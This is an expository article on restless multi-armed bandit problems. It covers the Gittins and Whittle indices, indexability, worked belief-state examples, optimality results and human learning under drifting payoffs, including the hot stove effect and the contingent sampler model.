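# Restless bandit problems: choosing between options whose payoffs drift

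## What makes a bandit problem restless

In a restless bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs keep changing even when nobody is choosing them. For example, when a commuter has two roads to work, traffic on the road not taken keeps changing, so what the commuter learned about it last month is less reliable today. The mathematician Peter Whittle set out the problem in 1988 as an extension of the multi-armed bandit problem, which dates back to the 1930s. Engineers have used it to choose among radio channels, and Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, used it to test whether people who experience bad outcomes learn to avoid risk.

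### The ordinary bandit problem

"One-armed bandit" is slang for a slot machine, and the arm is its lever. Niño-Mora (2010), in *Multi-armed restless bandits, index policies, and dynamic priority allocation*, explains "multi-armed bandit" as a picture of a gambler facing a row of slot machines, with a limit on how many to play at once. In the theory, each option is called an arm, and the gambler plays an arm by choosing it and rests it by not choosing it. The gambler makes these choices each period and wants the largest total payoff over all periods.

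The gambler learns about a machine only by playing it. Exploiting means playing the machine that looks best now, while exploring means playing another to learn about it, usually for a lower immediate payoff. A doctor with two treatments for one illness faces the same choice with every new patient, because the treatment with the better record so far may still be the worse one. Whittle described this as "a conflict evident in all human action: information versus immediate payoff", a line quoted by Weber (2013) in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*. Whittle also liked to tell how the problem had so drained Allied analysts during the war that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as a form of sabotage.

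Formally, each arm has a state, meaning its present condition, which determines its payoff and the odds of its next state. The states follow a Markov process, which means these odds depend on the current state and not on earlier ones. A state can be physical, such as the length of a queue, or it can be a record of evidence. In *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) describe a treatment with an unknown success rate by two counts, *s* successes and *f* failures, which both start at 1 to represent complete ignorance. The chance that the next patient recovers is then *s*/(*s* + *f*), and each new patient on that treatment adds 1 to one of the counts. This changes the arm's state, although the treatment's real success rate stays the same.

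"The largest total" needs a definition too, since the choosing may never end. One measure is the discounted reward, in which a payoff *t* periods away is multiplied by β^*t*, with β somewhat below 1. At β = 0.99, a payoff a hundred periods away counts for a little over a third as much as the same payoff today. Liu and Zhao (2008), in *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index*, point out that the formula also suits a chooser who values all payoffs equally but has a probability 1 − β of having to stop each period. The other measure is the long-run average, which is the total payoff over *T* periods divided by *T*, as *T* grows without limit. Low payoffs during an initial spell of exploring reduce the discounted reward considerably but don't affect the long-run average.

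### The Gittins index and its frozen arms

A computer can in principle solve any such problem by working out the best choice for every combination of states, but the number of combinations quickly becomes too large for this to be practical. Ten arms with ten states each have ten billion combinations. The problem had a reputation for being insoluble for decades, until John Gittins and D. M. Jones showed in 1974 that one number per arm is enough to find the best choice.

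That number is the Gittins index. To find it, imagine a second machine that pays a known, constant sum λ every period. The chooser may play the arm for as long as it seems worthwhile, then switch permanently to the constant machine. Starting with the arm is better only if λ is low enough, and the index is the λ at which the chooser is indifferent between starting with the arm and starting with the constant machine. It is also the highest discounted payoff per unit of discounted time that the arm can yield under the best possible rule for when to quit. In every period, the best policy is to play the arm with the highest index. Each index depends only on its own arm, so the chooser can solve a small problem for each arm instead of one enormous problem covering all of them.

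The index adds the value of learning about a treatment to its expected payoff. At a discount factor of 0.99, Villar and colleagues give an untried treatment with an even chance of success an index of 0.8699, which is 0.37 above its expected payoff. When the counts of successes and failures are both 6, the expected payoff is still 0.5, but the index falls to 0.6504 because there is little left to learn. A treatment with 2 successes and 3 failures has an expected payoff of only 0.4 but an index of 0.6726, so the next patient should get this treatment rather than the one with 6 of each, even though its record is worse.

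All of this holds when the chooser plays one arm per period, discounts the future, and can count on every resting arm to stay in the same state until it is played again. The last condition is especially important. If a resting arm's state is frozen, putting it off only delays its payoffs, and its index will be the same next week. If resting arms can spoil or improve, the value of playing one arm today depends on how all the others will change in the meantime, which makes the arms harder to evaluate separately.

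### Whittle's change

In Whittle's 1988 formulation, arms can change state even while they rest. Each arm has one set of odds for its next state when it is played and another when it rests, and it may have a payoff for each. The chooser plays exactly *M* of the *N* arms in each period and wants the highest long-run average payoff. *On an index policy for restless bandits* (Weber and Weiss, 1990) uses the terms "projects" and "effort" instead of "arms" and "play", which gives a better idea of the intended range. Weber's examples include workers who tire on the job and recover at rest, and a performer with more spinning plates than hands. A model that freezes resting arms cannot represent the plates, because the difficulty is that they slow down while the performer is busy with the others.

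Liu and Zhao note that ranking arms by the Gittins index is in general no longer optimal once resting arms move, or once the chooser plays several arms at a time, even if resting arms stay frozen. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, reports a proof by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that the restless problem is PSPACE-hard, so nobody expects a fast general method for solving it. This is true even if the arms move by fixed rules with no chance involved. Whittle proposed a workable but inexact rule that ranks arms by what people now call the Whittle index, which equals the Gittins index when resting arms are frozen.

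### Drift, wear and ignorance

A bandit problem is restless when its options can change even while nobody is choosing them, not merely when their payoffs vary. A useful test is to imagine leaving an option alone for a month, with no news of it, and ask whether to expect anything different afterwards.

A slot machine with constant odds pays different amounts from one play to the next, but leaving it unplayed for a month changes neither the machine nor the gambler's record of it. Its odds are fixed but unknown, so it belongs to the ordinary bandit problem. Tekin and Liu (2011), in *Online Learning of Rested and Restless Bandits*, add that if each payoff is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, it makes no difference whether the machine "moves" while unplayed. The next draw has the same odds either way.

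Playing an arm can change its state, and the problem is still an ordinary bandit problem if the state stays fixed while the arm rests. A tin of biscuits empties only when somebody eats from it, and a person gets faster on a new keyboard by using it. Often, though, the state also changes during rest, which makes the arm restless. A picked-over berry patch grows back, and a piano piece gets rusty without practice. In both cases, play moves the state in one direction and rest moves it back.

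An arm that changes only when played can still seem restless to one player if others play it too. *Learning in A Changing World* (2010) includes a case like this, in which several players choose arms without exchanging information. Similarly, a berry patch may change only when someone picks from it, but look different each time one picker returns because others have been there.

In a restless problem, an option can change even when nobody chooses it, just as traffic shifts whether or not the commuter is in it. Tekin and Liu have radio channels in mind, where other users come and go and the signal fades and returns regardless of who is listening. The chooser therefore has to consider how long ago they last tried each arm, which wouldn't matter if the arms stayed frozen between visits.

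A bandit problem can be restless even when the success rates are fixed. In a clinical trial with a set number of patients, the value of learning depends on how many patients are left to benefit from it. Villar and colleagues therefore add the number of remaining patients to the state of every treatment. That number falls for resting treatments as well as the one in use, which makes the problem formally restless. The ranking of treatments can then change as the trial proceeds. With 80 patients left, a treatment with counts of 2 and 3 outranks one with counts of 6 and 6, but with 40 left the order reverses, by 0.6075 to 0.6067.

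### Why it matters that the state is hidden

Restlessness alone gives no reason to explore. If the commuter has a live traffic map, and one car makes no difference to the traffic, the best policy is to take whichever road is faster that morning. Today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's traffic or reveal anything the map doesn't show, so each morning is a separate problem.

If playing an arm affects its state, the player may need to plan ahead even when every state is visible. A performer spinning plates can see them all but must still decide which to save first, perhaps passing up the one that would please the audience most. This planning is maintenance rather than exploration, which is useful only when some states are hidden. In *Wireless Channel Selection with Restless Bandits*, Kuhn and Nazarathy describe a transmitter that senses a channel's condition only by using it, so always using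 the channel that seems best may not give the best result over time.

The simplest arm with this property has two states, good and bad. It pays 1 in a period when it is good and 0 when it is bad. A good arm stays good in the next period with probability 0.9, and a bad arm turns good with probability 0.1, whether or not anyone plays it. Good and bad spells both last ten periods on average, so the arm is good half the time. Playing it reveals its state, since the payoff gives it away. Resting it reveals nothing. The chooser knows the odds and lacks only the current state. (A chooser who had to learn the odds as well would need to play the arm for several periods in a row, as *Learning in A Changing World* explains, because scattered visits show little of how one period leads to the next.)

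What the chooser has in place of the state is a belief, the probability that the arm is good. After a good result the belief for the next period is 0.9, and after a bad one it is 0.1. If the arm then rests, the belief has to allow for a switch that nobody saw. The arm can be good next period because it was good and stayed so, or because it was bad and turned. So a belief *b* becomes

0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*) = 0.1 + 0.8*b*.

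After a bad result, the belief *b* is 0.1. One period of rest raises it to 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.18, a second raises it to 0.1 + 0.144 = 0.244, and the next two raise it to 0.295 and 0.336. The belief keeps rising towards 0.5 but never passes it. After a good result, it falls towards 0.5 in the same way.

| Periods since the last play | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, if the result was bad | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.244 | 0.295 | 0.336 | 0.446 | 0.494 |
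| Belief, if the result was good | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.756 | 0.705 | 0.664 | 0.554 | 0.506 |

Each period of rest multiplies the gap between the belief and 0.5 by 0.8, so about half the gap is gone after three periods. The 0.8 is the arm's persistence, the difference between the chance of a good period after a good one (0.9) and after a bad one (0.1). Kuhn and Nazarathy show that, in general, the gap between the belief and its long-run level after *k* periods of rest is the original gap times the persistence to the power *k*. A result is useful at first and then goes stale only when the persistence is between 0 and 1. At 1, the arm never changes, so one play reveals its state permanently and the problem is back to a payoff that is fixed but unknown. At 0, the last result is no guide even one period later.

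Liu and Zhao treat the belief itself as the arm's state, which turns a problem with hidden states into a fully observed one. This also shows how the arm fits Whittle's formulation. Playing the arm doesn't change its real condition, but it moves the belief to 0.9 or 0.1, whereas resting the arm lets the belief drift towards 0.5.

Exploring can raise the long-run average payoff even when the trial itself has a lower expected payoff than the alternative. Suppose the chooser can play either the hidden arm or a safe option that always pays 0.55 per period. A chooser who has just had a bad result and always takes what looks better now will never play the arm again, because the belief cannot rise above 0.5 while the arm rests. That chooser earns 0.55 per period from then on. Another chooser takes the safe payoff for four periods after every bad result, then tries the arm again and stays with it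 for as long as it pays. At the time of the trial the belief is 0.336, so the arm's expected payoff that period is below the safe 0.55, and the trial fails about two times in three. But a failure loses only one period's safe payoff, while a success brings nine further good periods on average before the next bad one. This chooser's long-run average is about 0.665 per period. A chooser who could always see the arm's state would average 0.775.

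## The Whittle index and how it is worked out

Waiting four periods after a bad result worked well for the hidden arm. Whittle's method is a way to find such a rule for other arms too, including when there are many arms and a limited number of plays.

### From a quota to a price

The arms in a restless bandit problem affect each other only through the rule that the chooser plays exactly *M* of the *N* arms in each period. Without that rule, the chooser could treat every arm as a separate problem. Whittle's first step is to loosen the rule so that the chooser only has to average *M* arms per period over the long run. With *M* = 10, the chooser might play 14 arms in one period and 6 in the next. Any policy that obeys the strict rule also obeys the loose one, so the best average payoff under the loose rule is at least as high as under the strict rule.

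The next step replaces the loose rule, which requires the chooser to play *M* arms on average, with a payment. Suppose the chooser receives λ for each arm they rest and pays a fixed charge of λ(*N* − *M*) per period. A chooser who plays *M* arms on average rests *N* − *M* on average, and so breaks even on these payments. The chooser will want to play more than *M* arms on average if λ is too low, and fewer if it is too high. At the right λ, the chooser is content to play *M* arms on average without being required to. Mathematicians call such a payment a Lagrange multiplier.

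The fixed charge is the same whatever the chooser does, so it has no influence on their decisions. What remains is a sum with one term per arm, and each term depends only on that arm. The big problem has therefore split into *N* small ones. In each of them, the chooser decides every period whether to play a single arm or to rest it and collect λ. Weber writes the condition for the best choice in state *x* in a form equivalent to this:

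*g* + φ(*x*) = max { *r*₁(*x*) + E₁[φ], λ + *r*₀(*x*) + E₀[φ] }

Here *g* is the long-run average payoff, including the payments for resting, and *r*₁(*x*) and *r*₀(*x*) are the arm's own payoffs when played and when rested. The function φ(*x*) measures how much better it is to start from *x* than from some reference state, and E₁[φ] and E₀[φ] are its expected values next period after playing and after resting. The first expression in the braces is therefore the value of playing, and the second is the value of resting. The Whittle index of state *x* is the λ that makes them equal.

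Under the loose rule, the best policy is to play every arm whose index is above λ and rest every arm whose index is below it, choosing at random, in the right proportion, when the index equals λ. For the original problem, with its strict quota, Whittle proposed playing the *M* arms with the highest indices. This policy is not optimal in general.

The payment has the same role as the constant machine in the definition of the Gittins index. A chooser who leaves a frozen arm for the constant machine never has a reason to go back, because the arm will not have changed. A restless arm may become worth playing again, so the chooser can take the payment for a while and then return to the arm.

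### Indexability

For the index to make sense, a higher payment for resting must never turn a state where the chooser should rest into one where they should play. Whittle called this property indexability. Formally, as λ rises from −∞ to +∞, the set of states where resting is best must grow from no states to all of them without losing any.

This can fail, even though a higher payment makes resting now more attractive, because the chooser also cares about payments in later periods, and playing now may allow more rest later. Suppose a machine is due for a service. If the mechanic services it, it earns nothing this period, then runs unattended for two periods and earns 1 in each. If the mechanic leaves it alone, it earns 6 this period and then breaks down, and the mechanic spends the next two periods repairing it while it earns nothing. (Leaving it broken costs 100 per period, so the mechanic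 always does the repair at ordinary levels of payment.) Both courses take three periods and end with the machine due for a service again.

With a payment of λ added for each period in which the mechanic rests, skipping the service gives an average of (6 + λ)/3, and doing it gives (2 + 2λ)/3. At λ = 3, skipping is better, by 3 to 2.67. At λ = 5, servicing is better, by 4 to 3.67, because it allows two paid rests instead of one. Raising the payment for resting has changed the best action in this state from resting to playing. Zhang and Frazier (2022), in *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms*, describe the same failure using a cost per play: it may be best to play when the cost is low, rest when it is middling, and play again when it is high. More than one λ then makes the chooser indifferent in the same state, so there is no single number by which to rank that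 state.

Whittle showed that arms whose state changes only when they are played are always indexable. He knew of no simple test for restless arms, and Weber still called the matter "somewhat mysterious" in 2013. Researchers have mostly had to prove indexability separately for each kind of arm. Liu and Zhao did so for the hidden two-state arm, under both discounted and long-run average reward, and found a formula for its index.

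### The hidden arm against a safe option

For a single arm, a payment for resting is the same as a safe option, so the chooser either plays the hidden arm or takes a sure payoff *s*. As before, a good arm stays good with probability 0.9 and a bad one turns good with probability 0.1. For any *s* at which the arm is worth returning to, the best policy is to keep playing while the arm is good and to play it again in the *k*-th period after a bad result, with only *k* left to find.

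Write *b*(*k*) for the belief in that *k*-th period, so that *b*(1) = 0.1, *b*(2) = 0.18 and so on. Between one bad result and the next, the chooser first takes the safe payoff *k* − 1 times. Then they play the arm, which is good with probability *b*(*k*). If it is good, it gives ten good periods on average, counting the first. One bad period always ends the cycle. The expected length of a cycle is therefore (*k* − 1) + 10*b*(*k*) + 1 periods, and dividing the expected payoff by this length gives the long-run average:

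[(*k* − 1)*s* + 10*b*(*k*)] / [*k* + 10*b*(*k*)]

With *s* = 0.5, the safe option's reward equals the hidden arm's average reward, so any gain can only come from choosing when to play each one.

| Period of return, *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff at *s* = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.605 | 0.632 | 0.640 | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.620 | 0.579 | 0.500 |

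Always playing and never returning both give an average of 0.5. The best policy is to return in the fifth period, which gives 0.641, while a chooser who could always see the arm's state would get 0.75. Returning a period earlier or later lowers the average only slightly. Resting for just one period after a bad result achieves about three quarters of the possible gain.

The index comes from the same formula. Suppose the chooser is in the *k*-th period after a bad result and hesitates between playing now and waiting one more period. They should be indifferent if *s* makes the averages for *k* and *k* + 1 equal, so that *s* is the index of the belief *b*(*k*). Solving for it gives

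*s* = [10(*k* + 1)*b*(*k*) − 10*k* *b*(*k* + 1)] / [1 + 10*k* *b*(*k*) − 10(*k* − 1)*b*(*k* + 1)].

For *k* = 2, the beliefs are 0.18 and 0.244, and the index is (5.4 − 4.88)/(1 + 3.6 − 2.44) = 0.52/2.16, or about 0.24. The other values are calculated the same way, and the last column gives the limit after a very long rest.

| Periods since the bad result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
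| Belief | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.244 | 0.295 | 0.336 | 0.369 | 0.500 |
| Whittle index | 0.100 | 0.241 | 0.374 | 0.482 | 0.565 | 0.626 | 0.833 |
| Index minus belief | 0 | 0.061 | 0.130 | 0.187 | 0.229 | 0.257 | 0.333 |

A safe payoff of 0.5 lies between the indices for the fourth and fifth periods, so the chooser should rest in the fourth and play in the fifth, which matches the first table. The second table also shows indexability. As the safe payoff rises, the chooser waits longer before returning, and once that payoff passes 0.833, they never return after a bad result.

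The belief is also the arm's expected payoff in the coming period, so the bottom row shows the value of looking, which is how much expected payoff it is worth giving up now to see the arm's state. In the fifth period, for example, the chance of a good result is only about one in three, but the chooser should still prefer the arm to any safe payoff below 0.565.

Looking has no value when the result cannot change the next choice. With a safe payoff of 0.1, the chooser might as well play in every period, because the belief never falls below 0.1. The index of a belief of 0.1 is therefore also 0.1. The index also equals the belief at 0.9, the highest belief the chooser can have. Between these two beliefs, the value of looking is greatest at 0.5, when the chooser has no recent information about the arm.

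### Arms that differ

When all the arms are hidden arms of this kind with the same odds and payoffs, calculating the index doesn't change the choice, because the index rises with the belief and the arm with the highest index is also the one most likely to be good. A chooser who plays one arm at a time should stay with it while it is good and, after a bad result, switch to the arm left alone for longest. Liu and Zhao point out that the chooser doesn't need to know the odds for this, only that good periods tend to follow good ones. The rule is optimal in this case, even though it doesn't deliberately account for the value of looking. The chooser still returns to neglected arms, because the belief that an arm is good recovers while it rests.

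The index matters when arms differ. Suppose the second arm is good with probability 0.4 in each period, independently of its past. Observing it has no value for later choices, so its index is 0.4. After a bad result on the first arm, a chooser who goes by expected payoff returns to it in the eighth period, when the belief that it is good passes 0.4. A chooser who goes by the index returns in the fourth, when the first arm's index passes 0.4, and this raises the long-run average payoff from 0.572 to 0.597.

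The loss can be larger with more arms. In Liu and Zhao's simulations of seven radio channels with different odds and transmission rates, the Whittle rule came close to the optimum, while ranking by expected payoff fell significantly short of it. *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (Niño-Mora and Pellitero García, 2026) studies a health service that can contact only some of its patients each period to help them keep to their treatment. Contacting a patient is the only way to learn whether they have lapsed, and it also makes them more likely to adhere next period. In simulations with several types of patient, the Whittle rule was among the best performers, and ranking patients by immediate benefit could do much worse when the service could contact few of them.

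### How close the rule comes to the optimum

The Whittle rule is inexact, but a practical way to compute the true optimum for all restless bandits is unlikely to exist. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard. A fast method for solving it would therefore yield a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Particular cases can still be easy, such as the one with identical hidden arms.

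The loose rule provides a benchmark even when the optimum cannot be found. Suppose there are 100 hidden arms like the one above, and the chooser can play 50 at a time. At a payment of 0.565 for resting, returning to an arm in the fifth period is as good as returning in the sixth. The first policy plays an arm in 52% of periods and the second in 48%, so a suitable mixture plays exactly half the arms on average. This mixture earns about 0.390 per arm per period, and no policy that keeps to the strict quota can earn more. Choosing 50 arms at random would earn 0.25, and a chooser who could see every state would earn about 0.48.

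Whittle conjectured that his rule would approach this benchmark as the number of arms grew, with the fraction in play held constant. The idea is that chance fluctuations matter less in a large population, so a quota met on average is nearly met in every period. Weber and Weiss proved in 1990 that the best policy under the strict quota approaches the benchmark, but the Whittle rule is guaranteed to do so only under a further condition.

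With very many arms, a differential equation closely describes how the fraction of arms in each state changes under the rule. The conjecture is true on the condition that these fractions always settle at the same equilibrium, whatever mix of states the arms start in. Otherwise, the fractions may keep cycling, and the rule then repeatedly plays the wrong mix of arms. Weber and Weiss found an example of this with four states and 83.5% of arms in play, where Weber gives the rule's payoff as 9.9993 per arm against a benchmark of 10. Their numerical work suggested that such cases are extremely rare and the losses minuscule.

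That is reassuring, but the condition is hard to check, so researchers usually rely on simulation. *Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (Hong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces a policy that does not need this condition. A computer simulates a virtual copy of each arm and runs the copy under the best single-arm policy for the loose rule. The chooser then plays the real arms whose copies are in play, adding or dropping a few to meet the quota. Because the copies move independently, the number in play always stays close to the quota when there are many arms. A real arm and its copy eventually reach the same state by chance, and from then on they move together as long as they are treated the same way.

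The guaranteed limit on the shortfall per arm shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so quadrupling the number of arms halves it. In continuous time, this guarantee requires only a standard assumption that earlier work also made, but in discrete time it requires a further condition to ensure that arms and copies meet. Hong and colleagues tested their policy on an example in which the Whittle rule's shortfall never disappears, and their policy approached the optimum. When the older condition and another technical one hold, the Whittle rule's shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of arms, which is a much stronger guarantee than 1/√*N*.

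For discounted rewards, Zhang and Frazier used a separate price for each period up to a cutoff. If the arms start in an unusual mix of states, plays may be scarcer at first than later on, and the best ranking of states changes as the mix settles down. Whittle's single price cannot reflect this change. The shortfall per arm of Zhang and Frazier's policies also shrinks like 1/√*N*, and the policies need neither indexability nor the condition on equilibrium.

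### Noisy results and newer proofs

In the worked example, playing the hidden arm always reveals its state. Real trials are often less clear, since a good option can also fail. In Niño-Mora (2026), *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback*, a success proves that the arm is good, but a failure can happen in either state. One failure is therefore a much weaker reason to leave the arm. If an arm pays in only 80% of its good periods and the chooser's belief that it is good is 0.9, one failure lowers the belief for the next period to 0.61, whereas a fully revealing failure would lower it to 0.1. A second failure in a row lowers it to 0.29.

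Noise makes indexability harder to prove, because the belief no longer returns to one of two fixed values after every play. Earlier proofs covered only restricted cases. One required a discount factor of at most 0.5, which means a payoff next period counts at most half as much as one now. Niño-Mora proved that the conditions for indexability hold for part of the range of policies involved and tested the rest numerically, finding no violation. The resulting rule usually beat the alternatives, often by a wide margin. But its payoff was sometimes well below the benchmark, and in simulations with two types of arm, the gap showed no sign of closing as the number of arms grew. The benchmark may be higher than any policy can reach, so the rule's actual loss may be smaller than the gap.

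These results use a method based on policies of the form "play whenever the state is above this threshold". It compares how much payoff and how many plays the chooser gives up when the threshold rises slightly. If the payoff lost per play given up increases with the threshold, and some technical conditions hold, that ratio is the Whittle index. Niño-Mora's *Threshold-indexability of restless bandits with real interval state spaces* (2026) extends the method to long-run average reward for arms whose state can be any number in a range, as a belief can. It recovers the index that Liu and Zhao found for the hidden arm. For a sensor that tracks moving objects through noisy measurements, the proof under long-run average reward is still incomplete, but the paper reduces the gap to a few explicit conjectures.

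## The hot stove effect and how people choose when payoffs drift

The Whittle index is useful to a chooser who knows the odds and can calculate with them. People often do neither and instead judge each option by its past payoffs. This habit can keep them away from a good option permanently, because someone who stops choosing an option usually stops learning about it.

### How bad luck can look like caution

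Mark Twain wrote that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, or on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described the same pattern in people and organisations and called it the hot stove effect. They showed that repeating what has worked so far can also lead to risk avoidance, which observers often attribute to temperament or culture.

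Suppose a risky option pays 1 or 0 at even odds, whatever it paid before, and a safe option always pays 0.5. Both pay the same on average. A learner starts with the risky option, keeps a running average of its payoffs, and switches permanently to the safe option once that average falls below 0.5. Half of all learners get 0 on their first try and switch. Another eighth win once, then lose twice and switch with an average of one third. After three tries 37.5% are still choosing the risky option, after nine 24.6%, and after a hundred about 8%. An observer at that point would see 92% of learners choosing the safe option and might wrongly conclude that they dislike risk.

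Learners who gave up the risky option underestimate it, and they never correct this because they no longer see its payoffs. A learner with a lucky start overestimates it but keeps choosing it, so later results bring the average back towards 0.5.

Denrell and March found that the bias also affects new options, and that slower or less precise learning reduces it. If learners in the example try the option ten times before judging it, the share still playing after a hundred tries rises from 8% to about 15%. The drawback is that they also try a bad option ten times before judging it.

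Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias also appears when learners sample an option less after a poor start instead of quitting altogether. For example, a firm may prefer graduates of one university but hire a few from another when it can't find enough of them. In the paper's worked example, payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The average of all observed payoffs then has an expected value of −0.141, and about 59% of learners finish with an average below zero.

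To see why, suppose the first two payoffs average 1. The next ten have an expected total of 0, so the expected average of all twelve is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1 instead, the single extra payoff moves the expected average only to −2/3. The bias is larger when payoffs vary more, and it shrinks as samples accumulate. It reverses if the learner takes the larger sample after a bad start.

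This learner is biased partly because it trusts an average of three payoffs as much as an average of twelve. A Bayesian learner, who knows how good such options tend to be and gives small samples less weight, has no bias on average. But Denrell proves that when payoffs and the quality of options are both normally distributed, most Bayesian learners who sample more after a good start end up rating their option below the average for its kind. Learners who start badly take a small second sample, which rarely lifts their estimate above that average. The larger sample taken after a good start pulls some estimates below it and raises others enough to keep the mean estimate unbiased.

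### Partial and full feedback

The hot stove effect depends on partial feedback, where people see only the payoff of the option they chose. Under full feedback they also see what the other option would have paid, just as an investor can look up the price of a share after selling it. If the learners with the running average had full feedback, half of them would rate the risky option above 0.5 after any odd number of tries, and a learner who left the risky option would return to it when its average recovered. So if the hot stove effect is real, people should take fewer risks under partial feedback than under full feedback.

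Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, tested a case very close to the example. Participants chose 100 times between a sure 250 points and an option that paid 500 or 0. When the odds stayed even throughout, people with partial feedback chose the risky option 38% of the time, compared with 44% for people with full feedback. The difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than the strict quitting rule implies, so people must return to the risky option far more often than that rule allows. Missing information cannot explain why people with full feedback also chose the risky option less than half the time.

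The running-average rule predicts a much larger effect when the risky option seldom pays well. Suppose the risky option pays 10 in a tenth of tries and 0 otherwise, and the safe option pays 1. Nine in ten learners get 0 on the first try and abandon the risky option, while the one in ten who win still choose it after nine tries. With full feedback, 61% would have seen at least one win by then and would rate the risky option above the safe one. The gap between partial and full feedback is therefore 51 percentage points, compared with about 25 for the even-odds option after the same number of tries.

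Experiments do not generally show this pattern. Full feedback tends to make more difference when the risky option's good payoff is likely than when it is rare. This may be because people tend to rely on small samples of their experience. Someone who recalls five random results of the option that pays 10 has a 59% chance of recalling no win, so they may avoid it even with full feedback. When the rare event is a large loss, the two tendencies work in opposite directions. A small sample usually misses the loss, which makes the option look better than it is, while the hot stove effect leads people who have just suffered the loss to avoid the option.

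It is not clear whether the hot stove effect or reliance on small samples is stronger. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* cites 2003 results by Ido Erev and Greg Barron suggesting that reliance on small samples is stronger. But it adds that the clearest evidence of people neglecting rare events comes from experiments with full feedback, where the hot stove effect cannot arise. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017) combines the hot stove effect with a search for patterns and a tendency to switch after a surprise. Its model fitted data from an earlier prediction tournament better than the leading alternatives.

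For evidence from outside the laboratory, Denrell points to field data on executives' risk-taking and to findings that people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who never lends to strangers, for example, doesn't find out how many would have repaid the money.

### Biele, Erev and Ert's experiments

In all these examples the odds are fixed, so more evidence would eventually correct a learner's mistake. Biele and colleagues studied a restless bandit problem, where an option that paid badly last week may have improved since. In two experiments, participants chose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one. *Entry and exit decisions under public and private information* (Chernulich, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) describes the risky option as having two states, high and low, unknown to the participants. The option switched between them according to a Markov process, like the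 hidden arm in the earlier sections.

Biele and colleagues' main result was that, contrary to the hot stove effect, the typical participant did not learn to become risk averse. Choices also depended on the transition probabilities, the odds that the risky option would change state. Participants were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss, a pattern called positive recency. They also showed inertia, since even after a loss on the risky option they were more likely to choose it than after a safe choice.

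Biele and colleagues call the puzzle in these results the recency/hot stove paradox. Positive recency means that losses make people more likely to leave the risky option. If they can't see its payoffs while they are away, they should spend more and more of their time on the safe option, as the learners with the running average do. The participants were more likely to leave after losses, but they did not develop the expected aversion to risk.

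Recency leads to lasting avoidance of a risky option only if people seldom return to it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all risky choices win. A participant repeats a risky choice 80% of the time after a win and 60% of the time after a loss, and switches from the safe option to the risky one 30% of the time. This person shows both recency and inertia. On average they leave the risky option after 30% of risky choices, the same rate at which they return, so in the long run they choose each option half the time. If they returned after only 5% of safe choices, the risky share would fall to 14%, even though they reacted to wins and losses in the same way.

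Drift gives people a good reason to return to an option that paid badly. With the hidden arm and a safe payoff of 0.5, the best policy returns to the arm in the fifth period after a bad result and plays it in 52% of periods. Someone who followed this policy would react strongly to losses without avoiding risk overall.

The inertia in the experiments doesn't fit this explanation, though. When good and bad spells tend to last, the risky option is least likely to pay right after a loss, and its chances improve while it goes unchosen. Someone who understood this would be more willing to take the risky option after several safe choices than right after a loss. The participants did the opposite. They may have had good reason to return to the risky option, but they don't seem to have timed their returns by how likely it was to have recovered.

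### The contingent sampler

Biele and colleagues describe their results with a model called the contingent sampler. It assumes that people recall a few past experiences from situations like the present one and choose the option that did best in them, which doesn't require estimating any odds.

In the simplest version, the chooser recalls only one experience. If the hidden arm has just paid, the chooser remembers what followed an earlier payoff from that arm. Because a good arm stays good 90% of the time, that memory is usually a win, and the chooser plays the arm again. After a loss, the memory is a win only 10% of the time. If the arm stayed in the same state only 60% of the time, the memory would be a win 60% of the time after a payoff and 40% after a loss. The chooser therefore shows positive recency and adapts to the transition probabilities without calculating them.

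In the model, choosers also return more easily to an option after bad luck. Suppose a chooser remembers two wins and three losses from comparable situations. Someone who goes by the average of 0.4 will always prefer a safe 0.5, but someone who recalls one result at random will remember a win 40% of the time and try again. Dividing memories by situation further limits the effect of bad luck, since a loss during a bad spell is weak evidence of what usually happens after a win. But a chooser whose only relevant memory is a loss can recall only that loss. The model therefore still needs some early exploration, and it weakens the hot stove effect without eliminating it.

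### Do people explore on purpose?

A person who returns to an option because they happened to remember a win isn't deliberately giving up payoff for information. Knox, Otto and colleagues (2012), in *The Nature of Belief-Directed Exploratory Choice in Human Decision-Making*, tested whether people make that trade deliberately by comparing participants' choices and response times with those of an ideal chooser. In their task, known as the leapfrog task, one option starts at 10 points and the other at 20, and at any time the lower option may jump by 20 points and overtake the other. The increases are permanent, but participants see them only by choosing the option that jumped.

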